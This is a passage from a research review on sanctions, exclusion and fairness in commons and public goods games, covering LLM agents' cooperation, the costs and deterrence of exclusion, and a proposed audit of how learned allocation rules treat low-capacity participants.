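### Choosing whether to have sanctions

In some experiments, agents can avoid punishment by joining a group that does not allow it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven agents this choice in each of 15 rounds. Every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could spend further tokens to reward or punish one another. A reward gave the target 1 token, and a punishment took away 3.

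The team ran the experiment between January and March 2025, so its models are now about two years old. Llama-3.3-70B agents chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 in the human experiment the team based the game on. Agents using o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose that group only 28% of the time. They contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of their contributions were 5 tokens or less.

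The paper's data don't fully support its general conclusion that reasoning models become free riders. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions, contributed 11 tokens and never free rode. Two of the five reasoning versions were run only once. Rehm's newer models also used rules more when they reasoned at length. Under fatal scarcity, extended reasoning raised the share of all proposals that passed from 24% to 62%. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the contrast between their results, but together they rule out the simple claim that reasoning makes agents avoid enforcement.

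All the models rewarded more than they punished. They gave between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 for people in the original experiment. The models in *Outraged AI*, however, were harsher than people, so a model's severity in one game poorly predicts its severity in another, especially if only one of the games offers rewards.

### When one agent has more power

A powerful agent can take everything from the others without passing a rule. Borah (2026) tested this in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* with four agents sharing a pool of up to 120 dollars over 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the maximum. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has taken. In the version with a king, the other three agents first take up to 30 dollars each, and the king can then take any amount of the rest.

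Suppose the pool is full and the first three agents take 15 dollars each, leaving 75. If the king also takes 15, each of the four earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 dollars, and the pool refills. If the king takes all 75, it earns 25 dollars and the others earn 5 each, but the pool never refills. The king gains an extra 5 dollars in that round and gives up 20 in every later round.

Many models took far too much anyway. Borah tested eleven, from GPT-4o (2024) to Gemini 3.1 Flash (2026). On average, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 72.7% lower with a king than among equals. It was 34.5% lower with a "boss", who also moved last but could take no more than 30 dollars, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie about the size of the pool. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool alive in every run with an ordinary king. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what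 the others had left, and the pool never lasted beyond the first round.

GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly in a separate test, so a lack of understanding does not explain this. The weaker agents could not talk, punish the king or remove it, so the experiment can't show whether a vote would have restrained it. In Rehm's version with a single decision-maker, the sandbox likewise blocked any law that would have removed that agent, while every exile bill against the others took effect.

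## Measuring what exclusion costs

A log of exclusion spells records how long a rule keeps people out, but not how much they lose. In the flower-field game, the loss is easy to calculate in money because each flower a player keeps becomes a coin with a fixed cash value.

### The price of a spell

If four players share a full pool equally and return just enough to refill it, each can keep 14.3 coins a round for as long as the game lasts. A player who misses a round loses that amount. At the rate Koster and colleagues paid, £0.008 per coin, the losses are:

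| Length of exclusion | Coins lost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 14.3 | £0.11 |
| Three rounds | 42.9 | £0.34 |
| The last 35 of 40 rounds | 500 | £4.00 |

A player who kept 14.3 coins in all 40 rounds would earn £4.57, so someone permanently excluded after round 5 would lose seven-eighths of that.

In the first three experiments, exclusion cost less money because coins counted only up to a randomly chosen round. If every round was equally likely to be the cut-off, the last 35 rounds were worth an average of 225 coins, or £1.80. A three-round exclusion cost about £0.29 on average in rounds 6 to 8, but only £0.03 in rounds 36 to 38. The instructions warned players that coins earned late were less likely to count, so players had little reason to fear a late exclusion.

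The cost of a spell of exclusion in a real game depends on what the field was producing at the time, since a player who misses a round when the field produces nothing loses nothing. The amount each remaining player keeps overstates this cost because it includes part of the excluded player's share. With a full pool, for example, three players can keep 19 coins each while the fourth is out. The fourth player's loss is the group's total of 57.1 coins divided by four, or about 14.3 coins.

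### How long exclusion must last to deter

A player who receives 50 flowers and keeps them all earns 35.7 coins more than the sustainable share of 14.3. Each round of exclusion costs the player 14.3 coins, so the player still comes out ahead after two rounds (28.6 coins), but three (42.9 coins) are enough to make keeping everything a loss, provided the game is sure to continue.

The gain is 2.5 times what a player loses in one excluded round. This ratio is 1 divided by the growth factor of 0.4, and the same formula holds for any pool size and number of players. If returned flowers grew by only 10%, exclusion would have to last ten rounds to cancel the gain. Slow-growing resources need longer exclusions because the sustainable share is small compared with what a player can take at once.

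Exclusion deters less if the game might end first. If each further round comes with probability *p*, an exclusion of *n* rounds costs an average of

14.3 × (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ).

At *p* = 0.8, four rounds of exclusion cost 33.7 coins and five cost 38.4, so exclusion has to last at least five rounds to outweigh the gain of 35.7 coins.

| Chance that each further round takes place | Shortest exclusion that outweighs keeping one whole offer |
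|---|---|
| 100% | 3 rounds |
| 90% | 4 rounds |
| 80% | 5 rounds |
| 75% | 7 rounds |
| 70% | No length is enough |

If the chance of another round is below 71.4%, even permanent exclusion costs a player less than they gained from the offence. In the fourth flower-field experiment, where players stood to receive every coin they kept, the first 25 rounds were guaranteed, and after that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Three rounds of exclusion were therefore enough to outweigh the gain from an offence up to round 22, but five were needed for an offence in round 25 or later.

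Any longer exclusion costs the player more than is needed to deter a single offence. Under the proportional rule, a player who keeps one whole offer in round 5 gains 35.7 coins and loses 500, 14 times as much. Smaller offences can be deterred with shorter exclusions. A player who keeps 25 of 50 flowers gains 10.7 coins, which is less than the cost of being excluded for one round.

The learned planner usually excludes a player for one to five rounds, so some exclusions are shorter than the three-round mark and others are longer. If it always excluded a player for two rounds after a full grab and then offered 50 flowers again, the player could keep repeating the grab and average 16.7 coins a round, more than an honest player keeps. With three-round exclusions, the average would be 12.5.

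These figures assume that the planner punishes every such offence. If it punishes only half of them, the break-even length doubles from 2.5 rounds to five.

They also assume that the pool recovers. When one player keeps everything and the other three return 35.7 flowers each, the pool falls from 200 to 150. If those three share it and return the sustainable 71.4%, it stays at 150. They would have to return about 79% to bring it back to 200 in three rounds. While the offender is out, the three can still keep 14.3 coins each, because they are dividing a smaller pool among fewer people. If the offender comes back while the pool is still at 150, everyone's sustainable share drops to 10.7. Players with a vote would therefore have a reason to keep the offender out, even though the group's total would be the same either way.

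Finally, players have to connect the exclusion with what they did. Even in the later experiments, the instructions said only that the planner aimed for all players to earn as much as possible, without mentioning exclusion. Players could learn of the penalty only by being excluded or seeing someone else excluded, so the first exclusion in a game could hardly have deterred the offence that caused it.

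### Costs that continue after the spell

The price of a spell counts losses only until re-inclusion, but a player may keep losing coins afterward. A player who returns to offers of 25 flowers instead of 50 has a sustainable share of 7.1 coins, and loses as much over six rounds at that level as in the original three-round spell. The flower-field planner instead tended to make returning players fairly generous offers, which offsets part of the loss. An investigator should therefore add up what a player loses from the start of the spell until offers are back to normal, not just until the first usable offer.

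An excluded player also cannot practise or show the others that their behaviour has changed. How much the group loses by excluding someone depends on the game. A full flower field produces the same total surplus with three players as with four, but in a public goods game with a fixed return per unit given, losing a contributor reduces what the others earn. Experiments in which people expelled one another show how large that loss can be.

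### Expulsion by vote

In the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, members gave about 6 units on average just before they were expelled. If one of them had stayed and kept giving that much, each remaining member would have earned 1.2 units more per round (0.2 for each unit given), or 18 units in total for a group of 15. The voters paid a fee of only 0.25 units each, so most of the cost of an expulsion was easy to overlook.

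The expelled person lost more than any single voter did. Members of the second group soon stopped contributing and earned only their endowment of 5 units a round. In a main group of 12 people contributing 9.8 units each, a member earned about 23.7 units.

Even so, average earnings, including those of expelled members, were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it. Much of the benefit came from votes that served as warnings. Everyone could see how many votes each person had received, and those who received some votes but not enough for expulsion usually gave more in the next round.

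Four of the groups played two consecutive games with expulsion, and everyone expelled in the first game rejoined the main group for the second. The groups expelled nine people in the first game and five in the second. In rounds 10 to 13 of the second game, every remaining member gave the full 10 units, so at least four of the nine people expelled in the first game must have been among them. Expulsion, which was permanent within a game, had removed people who could learn to cooperate.

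The groups had mostly learned to avoid expulsion. Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, which was not followed by a vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept members from developing trust in one another. A learned rule that produces high returns through exclusion could have the same weakness, which would stay hidden until someone switched the rule off.

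*Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) studied a milder form of expulsion with 460 students in groups of five. The game had four phases of five rounds. If more than half of the other members voted to exclude someone, that person still received the full endowment but had no part in the public good until the next phase. Half the groups decided by majority vote at the start of each phase whether to allow exclusion. The option was free in some of these groups, and in the others it cut everyone's endowment from 10 tokens to 8.

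| | No exclusion | Free exclusion option | Costly exclusion option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, as a share of endowment | 41% | 76% | 74% |
| Average earnings per round, excluded members included | 14.1 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| Average earnings per round of members still in the group | 14.1 | 16.3 | 12.9 |

Contributions rose by about the same amount in both versions, but groups that paid for the option ended up poorer than groups without it. Even so, support for the costly option rose from 16% of votes in the first phase to 49% in the last, while support for the free one rose from 37% to 80%. The remaining groups played the same sequences of games without voting on the rule, and their results were similar. This is weak support for applying the findings to a planner that nobody voted for, since the members of these groups still chose whom to exclude.

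The gains were modest because groups shrank. If everyone gives all 10 tokens, each member earns 20 in a group of five, 16 in a group of four, and 12 in a group of three. In a group of two, each would earn only 8, so both do better to keep their tokens. By the end of a phase, about 12% of groups with the free option had shrunk to two members, while 24% still had all five.

Excluded members earned about 6 fewer tokens a round than those who stayed. After returning, they gave more than before but still less than the others, and they were more likely than other members to be voted out. Reputation cannot explain these repeat exclusions, because the screen listed contributions in a random order each round, so nobody could tell who had been excluded before.

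### Suspension and return

The suspensions that Solda and Villeval tested are closer to what the flower-field planner does, because suspended members came back during the same game. In their experiment with 208 people, members could take up to 20 units a round from the common account. In groups with at least three active members, they took an average of 16.9 units when suspension was impossible, 10.1 when it lasted one round, and 5.0 when it lasted three.

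The break-even calculation does not predict the difference between one round and three. If all four members take nothing, each earns 32 units. A member who takes 20 earns 44, a gain of 12. A one-round suspension cuts the next round's earnings from 32 to 10, a loss of 22, so one round should have been enough. A likely explanation is that a suspension needed two votes, so nobody could count on it. A one-round suspension deters this offence only if the offender thinks it is at least 55% likely, whereas a three-round suspension needs a likelihood of only 18%. Long exclusions can make up for unreliable enforcement, but the people who are caught are then punished more heavily because others are not caught. A planner that punishes reliably has less need for long exclusions.

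Suspension did not clearly change the group's average earnings, which stayed between 21.6 and 22.6 units a round in every version. Active members earned about 25 to 26 units, compared with 22 for people in groups without suspension. Suspended members earned far less, a loss that cannot be seen from the group average alone.

After a fixed three-round suspension, people took about 4 units less on their return than after a fixed one-round suspension. But when the group chose the length, people suspended for two or three rounds took about 3 units more than those suspended for one. Selection may explain part of this reversal, since groups gave longer suspensions to the worst offenders, and statistical controls for earlier behaviour cannot remove that effect entirely.

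Returning members could also take revenge by voting to suspend everyone else:

| Suspension | Share who voted to suspend everyone else on their return |
|---|---|
| One round, fixed | 43% |
| Three rounds, fixed | 27% |
| One round, chosen by the group | 8% |
| Two rounds, chosen by the group | 50% |
| Three rounds, chosen by the group | 46% |

A one-round suspension caused far less resentment when the group could have chosen a longer one, presumably because it looked lenient. The planner also varies the length of its exclusions, but players may not see a short one as lenient if they don't think of a program as having chosen it. They also could not vote to exclude the planner, so resentful players could only keep more flowers, which would hurt the other players and probably lead to another exclusion.

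Results from studies where players vote on exclusion may understate how well the threat works when a machine makes it. Kittel and Neuhofer, in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game*, point out that if voting costs money, self-interested members will never carry out the threat, so in theory the length of the exclusion should not matter. Solda and Villeval report that Kittel and Neuhofer nonetheless found a stronger effect from permanent exclusion than from exclusion for one round. A machine planner pays nothing to exclude someone and does not need a majority, so players have less reason to doubt its threat.

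### Distress at being left out by a machine

These prices don't include how exclusion feels. Psychologists usually study this with Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch in which the other players stop throwing to the participant. In *How low can you go*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) convinced participants that the other players were a computer. Those the computer left out reported lower feelings of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, and the effect was comparable to that of exclusion by humans. According to the summary of the experiments in *Mobile Health Interventions*, excluded participants received the ball only once or twice, at the beginning, and felt bad even when told that the other characters were following a script.

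Newer work suggests that it matters who does the excluding. In *Who ignores you matters* (Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier, 2026), 117 participants worked on a manufacturing task with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot that either included or ignored them. Being ignored threatened people's sense of belonging, self-esteem and meaningful existence, most strongly with a human and least with an industrial robot. Participants tended to think that a human who ignored them disliked them, but that a robot that did so had a mechanical or programming fault.

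That explanation may spare people's feelings, but it weakens deterrence, because someone who takes an exclusion for a malfunction has no reason to return more flowers. *Who Ignores You Matters* also reports that ignored participants were less motivated to win their coworker over by being more pleasant or showing off. If people react to a planner in the same way, they could lose money and effort to an unexplained exclusion without learning anything from it.

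Sometimes the machine does cause the exclusion. In *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot called Ameca held practice job interviews in German with 35 international students, in groups of five. The robot used a gaze-tracking program to choose whom to question, and it had not been programmed to leave anyone out. Where people stood strongly affected how much attention they got. Age, gender, height and German skills had no clear effect of their own, although 35 people are too few to rule out smaller effects. Most participants correctly attributed the attention they got to their position, but seven thought the content of their answers had mattered more.

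People who received less attention felt more excluded, and those who felt excluded were less likely to feel recognised and valued. Feelings of exclusion rose more steeply once a person's share of the attention fell below about 11%, roughly half an equal share. This threshold may not apply in other settings. Each group had only eight questions, so one question made up about 12.5% of the total, and the threshold may only separate people whom the robot asked once from people it never asked. Setting the shares deliberately would show more clearly where partial exclusion begins, as Erel, Cohen and colleagues did in *Excluded by Robots*, where two robots threw a participant 10%, 33% or 75% of the balls. This matters for the flower-field game, where a player offered two flowers from a full pool does not count as excluded but could easily feel that way.

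Exclusion can also affect people who only watch it. In *Beyond Attention*, some participants stepped back or encouraged a neglected person to speak. In *How low can you still go* (Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone, 2025), observers felt worse after seeing human players leave a robot out, and thought less of those players. Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* reports that people usually threw the ball more often to a bot that another person had ignored. Flower-field players can see one another's offers, but they cannot pass flowers to someone the planner has excluded. A rule that works in that game might therefore work less well in a real group, where members could quietly support the excluded person.

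This research is hard to apply to learned rules mainly because its participants had done nothing wrong. A flower-field player who kept a whole offer may feel less hurt by exclusion because it seems deserved, while one who lost access after returning a sizable amount may feel worse than any Cyberball player. The experiments also lasted minutes and cost participants little or no money.

This would not be difficult to test in the flower-field game. In some experiments, Koster and colleagues already asked players to rate statements about fairness, clarity and their earnings, but not about being left out. Researchers could add the standard questions on belonging and control, and ask excluded players why they think they were excluded. Comparing those answers with the log would show whether any players had learned what the planner was punishing them for.

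## Telling those who cannot contribute from those who will not

Losing three rounds of income may be a fair penalty for a participant who kept everything they were offered, but not for one who had nothing to spare. How hard a rule is on the poor depends first on how it measures a contribution. It could count the amount a participant gives, the share of their endowment they give, or the share of what they are able to give.

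### Who gets punished when incomes are hidden

People make this choice too when they punish one another. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, found that people judge others by the amount they contribute when they have no other information. In the second of four experiments, groups of five played a public goods game online for ten rounds. The experimenters randomly assigned the players incomes of 55, 19, 13, 9 and 4 units a round, in line with the distribution of pre-tax income across US households. They doubled all contributions and divided them equally, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every player.

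After seeing the contributions, players could spend up to 2 units on each of the others. In some groups, each unit spent took 3 units from the target, and in others it added 3. Players in some groups saw everyone's income, while the rest knew only their own and the group's total of 100.

The poorest players gave an average of 2.83 of their 4 units, or 71%. The richest gave 20.49 of 55, or 37%. When incomes were hidden, players punished the poor more and rewarded the rich more, and both patterns reversed when incomes were visible. The finding about punishment of the poor is the least certain because it barely reached statistical significance.

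Contributions were higher when incomes were visible, and the final Gini coefficient was 0.169 instead of 0.238. The poorest players earned about 6.3 units more per round, which is more than their whole income, and the richest earned 5.4 less. When incomes were hidden, the richest players also gave less and less as the game went on, and punishment aimed at small contributions missed them.

Punishment also hurt the poor more. A player who spent the maximum of 2 units on punishing someone took away 6 units, which is more than the poorest player's income for the round but only 11% of the richest player's.

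In the third experiment, players earned their place in the income ranking through a counting task, and everyone knew that the incomes followed the US distribution. The results were similar, with a final Gini coefficient of 0.255 when individual incomes were hidden and 0.124 when they were visible. Players evidently had to see who was poor, not just know that incomes were unequal in general.

Poorer players gave a larger share of their money in another study too. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes a game in which players who started with 20 euros gave an average of 1.43 euros a round, and those who started with 60 gave 2.80. Over ten rounds, the poorer players gave about 71% of their money and the richer players about 47%.

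Some results suggest that people care about how much a member is able to give, as well as the share of income the member gives. When incomes were visible, players in the second experiment punished the richest member most even when that member had given the same percentage as the others. Hauser and colleagues suggest that spite may have been one reason, but players may also have thought that someone with 55 units could spare a larger percentage than someone with 4.

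In the fourth experiment, 313 people chose which of five schools' parents should pay a new tax. Parents at the poorest school had donated an average of $353, about 1.0% of the local median income, and those at the richest had donated $1,486, or 2.0%. Although parents at the poorest school had given less by both measures, the share of people who chose to tax them fell from 41.5% to 7.1% when incomes were visible, while the share who chose to tax parents at the richest school rose from 4.4% to 77.3%.

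### Three payout rules and a planner trained on votes

Like players who cannot see incomes, a planner that receives only the amounts contributed cannot tell whether someone who gives little has little to give. The planner that Koster and colleagues trained in 2022 also received each player's endowment. One player in each group had 10 coins a round, and the other three each had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6.

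The team compared the planner with three standard rules named after positions in political philosophy. In the formulas below, *c* is a player's contribution, *e* is the player's endowment, *C* is the sum of *c* over all four players, and *P* is the sum of *c*/*e* over all four players. The last two columns show the payouts when one player gives 5 of 10 coins and the other three each give 3 of 4.

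| Rule | Payout to a player | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* / 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × *c* | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* × (*c*/*e*) / *P* | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for giving a large share of their coins, but it can discourage the richest player from contributing. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and the other three have 4 each. If all four give everything, each receives a quarter of 1.6 × 22 = 35.2 coins, which is 8.8. The richest player would have kept 10 by giving nothing. Giving everything leaves this player better off only if the others have more than 5 coins each and give them all.

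Real players behaved roughly as this predicts. In a first experiment with 756 people, poorer players quickly learned to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian rule. The richest player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less.

The team trained the planner with virtual players that imitated how people contribute and vote. In pilot games, a person's payout relative to their endowment best predicted their vote, so the virtual players voted on that basis. An extra coin therefore counted five times as much towards the vote of a player endowed with 2 coins as towards that of a player endowed with 10. The planner learned to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-made rules in simulated elections.

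The learned rule also paid players mainly according to the share of their endowment they gave. Unlike the liberal egalitarian rule, it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of it.

In the main test, 2,508 people played under the learned rule and one of its rivals, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Against this last rival, the result depended on how poor the other three players were:

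| Endowment of the other three | Real votes for the learned rule | Virtual players' votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |

Koster and colleagues report that the learned rule won 47.4% of the vote at the greatest inequality, but that figure combines the last two rows and could differ from a tie only by chance. In the most unequal groups alone, the rule won just 43.5%, which the simulation had not predicted.

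The half-endowment line may be part of the reason. Players can give only whole coins, so someone with 2 coins can give 0%, 50% or 100%. Giving one coin puts them right at the line, and only giving both puts them above it. Another possible reason is that only 322 of the 4,809 games the virtual players learned from had exactly these endowments.

### The cost of neglecting the richest player

The team also trained a planner on self-interested simulated players. When endowments were unequal, it paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes, and gave little to the richest. In the most unequal groups, the richest player held 10 of the 16 coins that could go into the fund. Real players in the richest position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poor.

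Of 736 people who tried both planners, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of people. People had no clear preference when endowments were equal. The simulated players were evidently a bad predictor of how a rich person reacts to being excluded, so a rule meant to favour poor players cost them money.

People did no better in the planner's place. The team trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, 62.4% of players preferred the learned rule to the human referee. The referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing generously relative to what they had.

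These votes are weaker evidence about people with unusual needs. The poorer players in this game were always the majority, but people who are ill or have many dependants are often in a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training on majority votes can favour the majority at the minority's expense, and suggest adding protections to the planner's objective.

### When half the endowment is too much to ask

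Nobody in this game needed coins to live on. If each player needed 3 coins a round, a player with 4 coins could give at most 1, which is 25% of the endowment and below the half-endowment line. In general, a player with endowment *e* and unavoidable needs *n* can give at most (*e* − *n*)/*e* of the endowment, and cannot reach the line if *e* is less than 2*n*.

| Endowment | Most the player can give | Share of endowment | Can reach half? |
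|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | Yes |
| 8 | 5 | 62.5% | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | Only by giving everything they can spare |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | No |

Now suppose that a player with 10 coins gives 5, and three players with 4 coins each give the 1 coin they can spare. The fund grows to 12.8 coins. The third row of the next table is a simplified version of the learned rule that pays nothing at all below the line:

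| What the rule counts | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of endowment | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Share of endowment, with nothing below half | 12.8 | 0 |
| Share of capacity | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Under the third rule, the poorer players get nothing back even though they have given everything they could. They would be better off keeping their coin, and once they do, their record is identical to a free rider's. If their next endowment depended on the payout, as in the flower field, they could end up in a poverty trap.

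Counting contributions as a share of capacity fixes this but creates other problems. The richer player has given 71% of capacity but gets back only half of the 5 coins, and so has even more reason to withdraw than under the liberal egalitarian rule. A designer could avoid this by using capacity only to decide whom to punish and dividing the fund another way.

The measure is also undefined for a player with no capacity, because the share is then zero divided by zero. The rule needs an explicit exception for that case, or the treatment of the people with the least will depend on how the software handles the error.

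Small errors in estimating need affect poorer players most. If the planner's estimate of the 3-coin need is off by up to half a coin in either direction, the richer player's contribution is measured as 67% to 77% of capacity, and the poorer player's as 67% to 200%. A rule that punishes anyone below 75% could therefore punish someone who gave everything they could spare.

### Feigned need

If a rule excuses people who cannot contribute, some who can will pretend that they can't. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and need to keep 3, and the planner divides the fund in proportion to the share of claimed capacity that each player gives. If all four are honest, each gives 7 and ends the round with 14.2 coins. If one claims to need 9 and gives 1, that is also 100% of the claimed capacity, so the planner still divides the fund equally. The liar ends with 17.8 coins and the others end with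 11.8 each.

The liar gains 0.6 coins for each of the 6 coins hidden, the same as a free rider gains under equal division. An allowance that anyone can claim without proof therefore brings back the original dilemma.

*Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* (2021) reports three experiments, with 204 participants in total, in which players of a game could ask one another for help. When players could not see one another's resources, they were more likely to ask for help they didn't need and to refuse help they were able to give. Both behaviors hurt players in real need. Bornstein and Weisel (2010), in *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in "Noisy" Social Exchange*, found that punishment was much less effective at enforcing cooperation when cheating was harder to see.

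Learned rules have no built-in protection against players who hide what they could contribute. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that such rules may not withstand strategic behavior, and they describe simulated taxpayers that learned to move income from one tax year to another. A player could similarly hide coins just before a planner measures capacity. This problem did not arise with the 2022 planner because the experimenters set the endowments and nobody could hide them.

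Pretending to be in need may do less damage in some settings, however. Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023, *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*) simulated herders who needed at least 64 animals to survive and lost about 30% of their herd in one year out of ten. Herders who fell short could ask a partner for animals, and partners gave only what they could spare. Refusing to help always lowered survival in the long run, especially in larger groups, while false requests had little or no effect. They conclude that people should favour those in need but lean towards generosity when unsure.

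Two features of the model limit what designers can learn from it. Every herder in a group was equally likely to make false requests, so the model did not test what happens when one liar exploits honest partners. Animals given to a liar also stayed in the group and kept breeding, whereas flowers that are kept in the flower field leave the game. False claims would therefore do more harm in the flower field, so the case for generosity there has to rest on the harm of wrongly excluding someone.

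### Verifying capacity

Giving everyone the same allowance can limit lying. If the rule exempts each player's first 3 coins, nobody has to claim to need them. But the allowance won't cover a player whose needs are unusually high, so the planner would still have to check individual claims.

Checking works best for things that leave a record, such as income or a failed harvest. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2024), in *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, point out that needs are often impossible to verify objectively. People may overstate them to get more, or understate them because they have no proof or are ashamed. People also lose privacy and dignity when they have to prove a need. A strict check could therefore stop many false claims and still exclude the people it was meant to protect.

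Making needs public can also change what people think is enough. In the team's experiment, two members of a group of three had to agree on how to divide a sum among all three. Each member needed a minimum amount to go on to a paid task. When everyone could see these minimums, more people received what they needed, but those with low needs tended to receive less. The two members who made the deal often used the minimum as a target, whereas they were more inclined to share equally when needs were hidden.

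A planner could avoid some of this by checking claims in confidence. But if members can see the amounts and punish one another, they might well punish a poor member the planner had just excused, as the hidden-income groups showed. The planner could instead show each contribution as a share of capacity and keep the amounts private, though the other members would then have to trust its assessment.

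### Inferring capacity from behaviour

A planner can also estimate people's capacity to contribute from what they do. The flower-field planner, for example, could make a generous offer to someone who has returned nothing and see how they respond.

Suppose that half the players who return nothing are unable to contribute and half are unwilling, and that after a generous offer, 80% of the unable players contribute, compared with 30% of the unwilling. Among those who still return nothing, the chance that a player is unable falls from 50% to 22%. After a second generous offer with no return, it falls to 8%.

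Whether that is low enough depends on how the designer weighs the two possible mistakes. If one false exclusion is as bad as letting four free riders stay, exclusion is justified only when the chance that the player is unable is below 20%. Exclusion would then require two failed offers rather than one. Some free riders would contribute just to pass the test, but the group would still get their contribution, which makes this less of a problem.

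Inference also encourages manipulation, especially when a lot depends on one cut-off. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2022) studied a large welfare programme in Georgia and found that manipulation by households jumped at a key benefit threshold. The households had a total income of only about $100 a month, so people who cheat at a threshold may still be poor. The half-endowment line would give players a similar reason to hide coins, since a small change in their apparent endowment could decide whether they receive a normal payout or almost nothing. Replacing the cut-off with a gradual scale would make small lies less profitable.

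A more serious weakness of the two-offer calculation is that it treats the two failures as independent. A player who had one bad harvest may well recover in time for the second offer, but someone with a long illness may have to spend both offers on treatment. Each offer would then raise the planner's estimate of the probability that this person is a free rider. Generous offers can reveal a temporary shortage, but a player whose needs are permanently high must have another way to prove them.

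## Testing whether a rule treats low-capacity participants fairly

The builders of a rule can test whether it shuts out people with little to give, before anyone complains, by running it on simulated participants whose needs they know. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit that compares how a learned allocation rule treats participants with different capacities.

The nearest thing is a testing program that Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, built to search for games in which trained agents end up with very unequal rewards. It scores each game with Jain's index, which is

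(sum of rewards)² / (number of agents × sum of squared rewards).

The index is 1 when all agents receive the same amount and 1/*N* when one of *N* agents receives everything. In two of their test environments, Wang and Xie counted a game as unfair if it scored 0.80 or less. In the third, where three agents gather food and one is twice as strong as the others, the cutoff was 0.67. A game scores 0.67 there if one agent gets nothing and the other two share equally, whether the agent left out is the strong one or a weak one.

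Researchers have used most of the parts of a fuller test, but not together. Balaguer and colleagues gave simulated players endowments of 0.2 to 1 unit. Koster and colleagues reported results separately for richer and poorer players in 2022, and recorded periods of exclusion in their flower-field study. The procedure below combines these methods with a few others, using the flower field as the example.

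### The procedure

The tester begins by giving each simulated player a need *n*, the number of flowers the player must keep each round. If the player's offer is *e*, capacity is

*k* = *e* − *n*, or 0 if the offer does not cover the need.

The next test compares matched pairs of players who are equally willing to contribute but not equally able. Willingness is the share of capacity that a player returns. If both members of a pair return 100% of capacity from an offer of 50, the one who needs 5 flowers returns 45 and the one who needs 20 returns 30. The cleanest way to compare them is to run the same game twice with the same random numbers, changing only one player's need. This follows the idea of counterfactual fairness, which *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) explains with the example of whether a woman applying for a job would have had the same chance of being hired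 if she had been a man. Answering that requires knowing what else would have been different, which is hard in real life but easy in a simulation whose author specified the causes. The tester should repeat the comparison at lower levels of willingness, including zero, because a rule should also treat two free riders alike, whatever their needs.

Each pair then plays with a full pool and with a scarce one, because the flower-field planner is harsher when flowers are short. Every game in its training began with 200 flowers, so a game that began with 40 would be unlike any it was trained on. It is better to let the other players run the pool down for a few rounds before starting the comparison.

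For each player, the tester counts the rounds in which the pool held at least four flowers, enough to offer one to each player (*T*), and the number of those rounds in which the player was excluded (*X*). The tester leaves out the other rounds so that a collapse of the pool isn't mistaken for punishment. The tester also counts the player's exclusion spells (*S*) and the number of those that ended in re-inclusion (*B*).

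| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exclusion rate | *X* / *T* |
| Average spell length | *X* / *S* |
| Chance of return, per excluded round | *B* / *X* |
| Surplus after need | sum over all rounds of (offer − return − need) |
| False-exclusion rate | *F* / *A* |

In the last row, *A* is the number of players who returned their full capacity in every round until their first exclusion or the end of the game, and *F* is how many of them the rule excluded. The tester has to judge capacity before the exclusion starts, because an excluded player has a capacity of zero, and even a confirmed free rider would then count as returning their full capacity.

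The chance of return uses spells that were still running when the game ended. In the earlier example, the five spells lasted 41 rounds in total and included three returns, so the chance is 3 in 41, or about 7% a round. Surplus after need is negative for a player whose offers did not cover what they had to keep.

The false-exclusion rate means little unless the tester calculates it separately for each level of need. Suppose 80 players return their full capacity, and 10 of them have high needs. If the rule wrongly excludes four of those 10 and none of the others, the false-exclusion rate is 5% overall but 40% among players with high needs.

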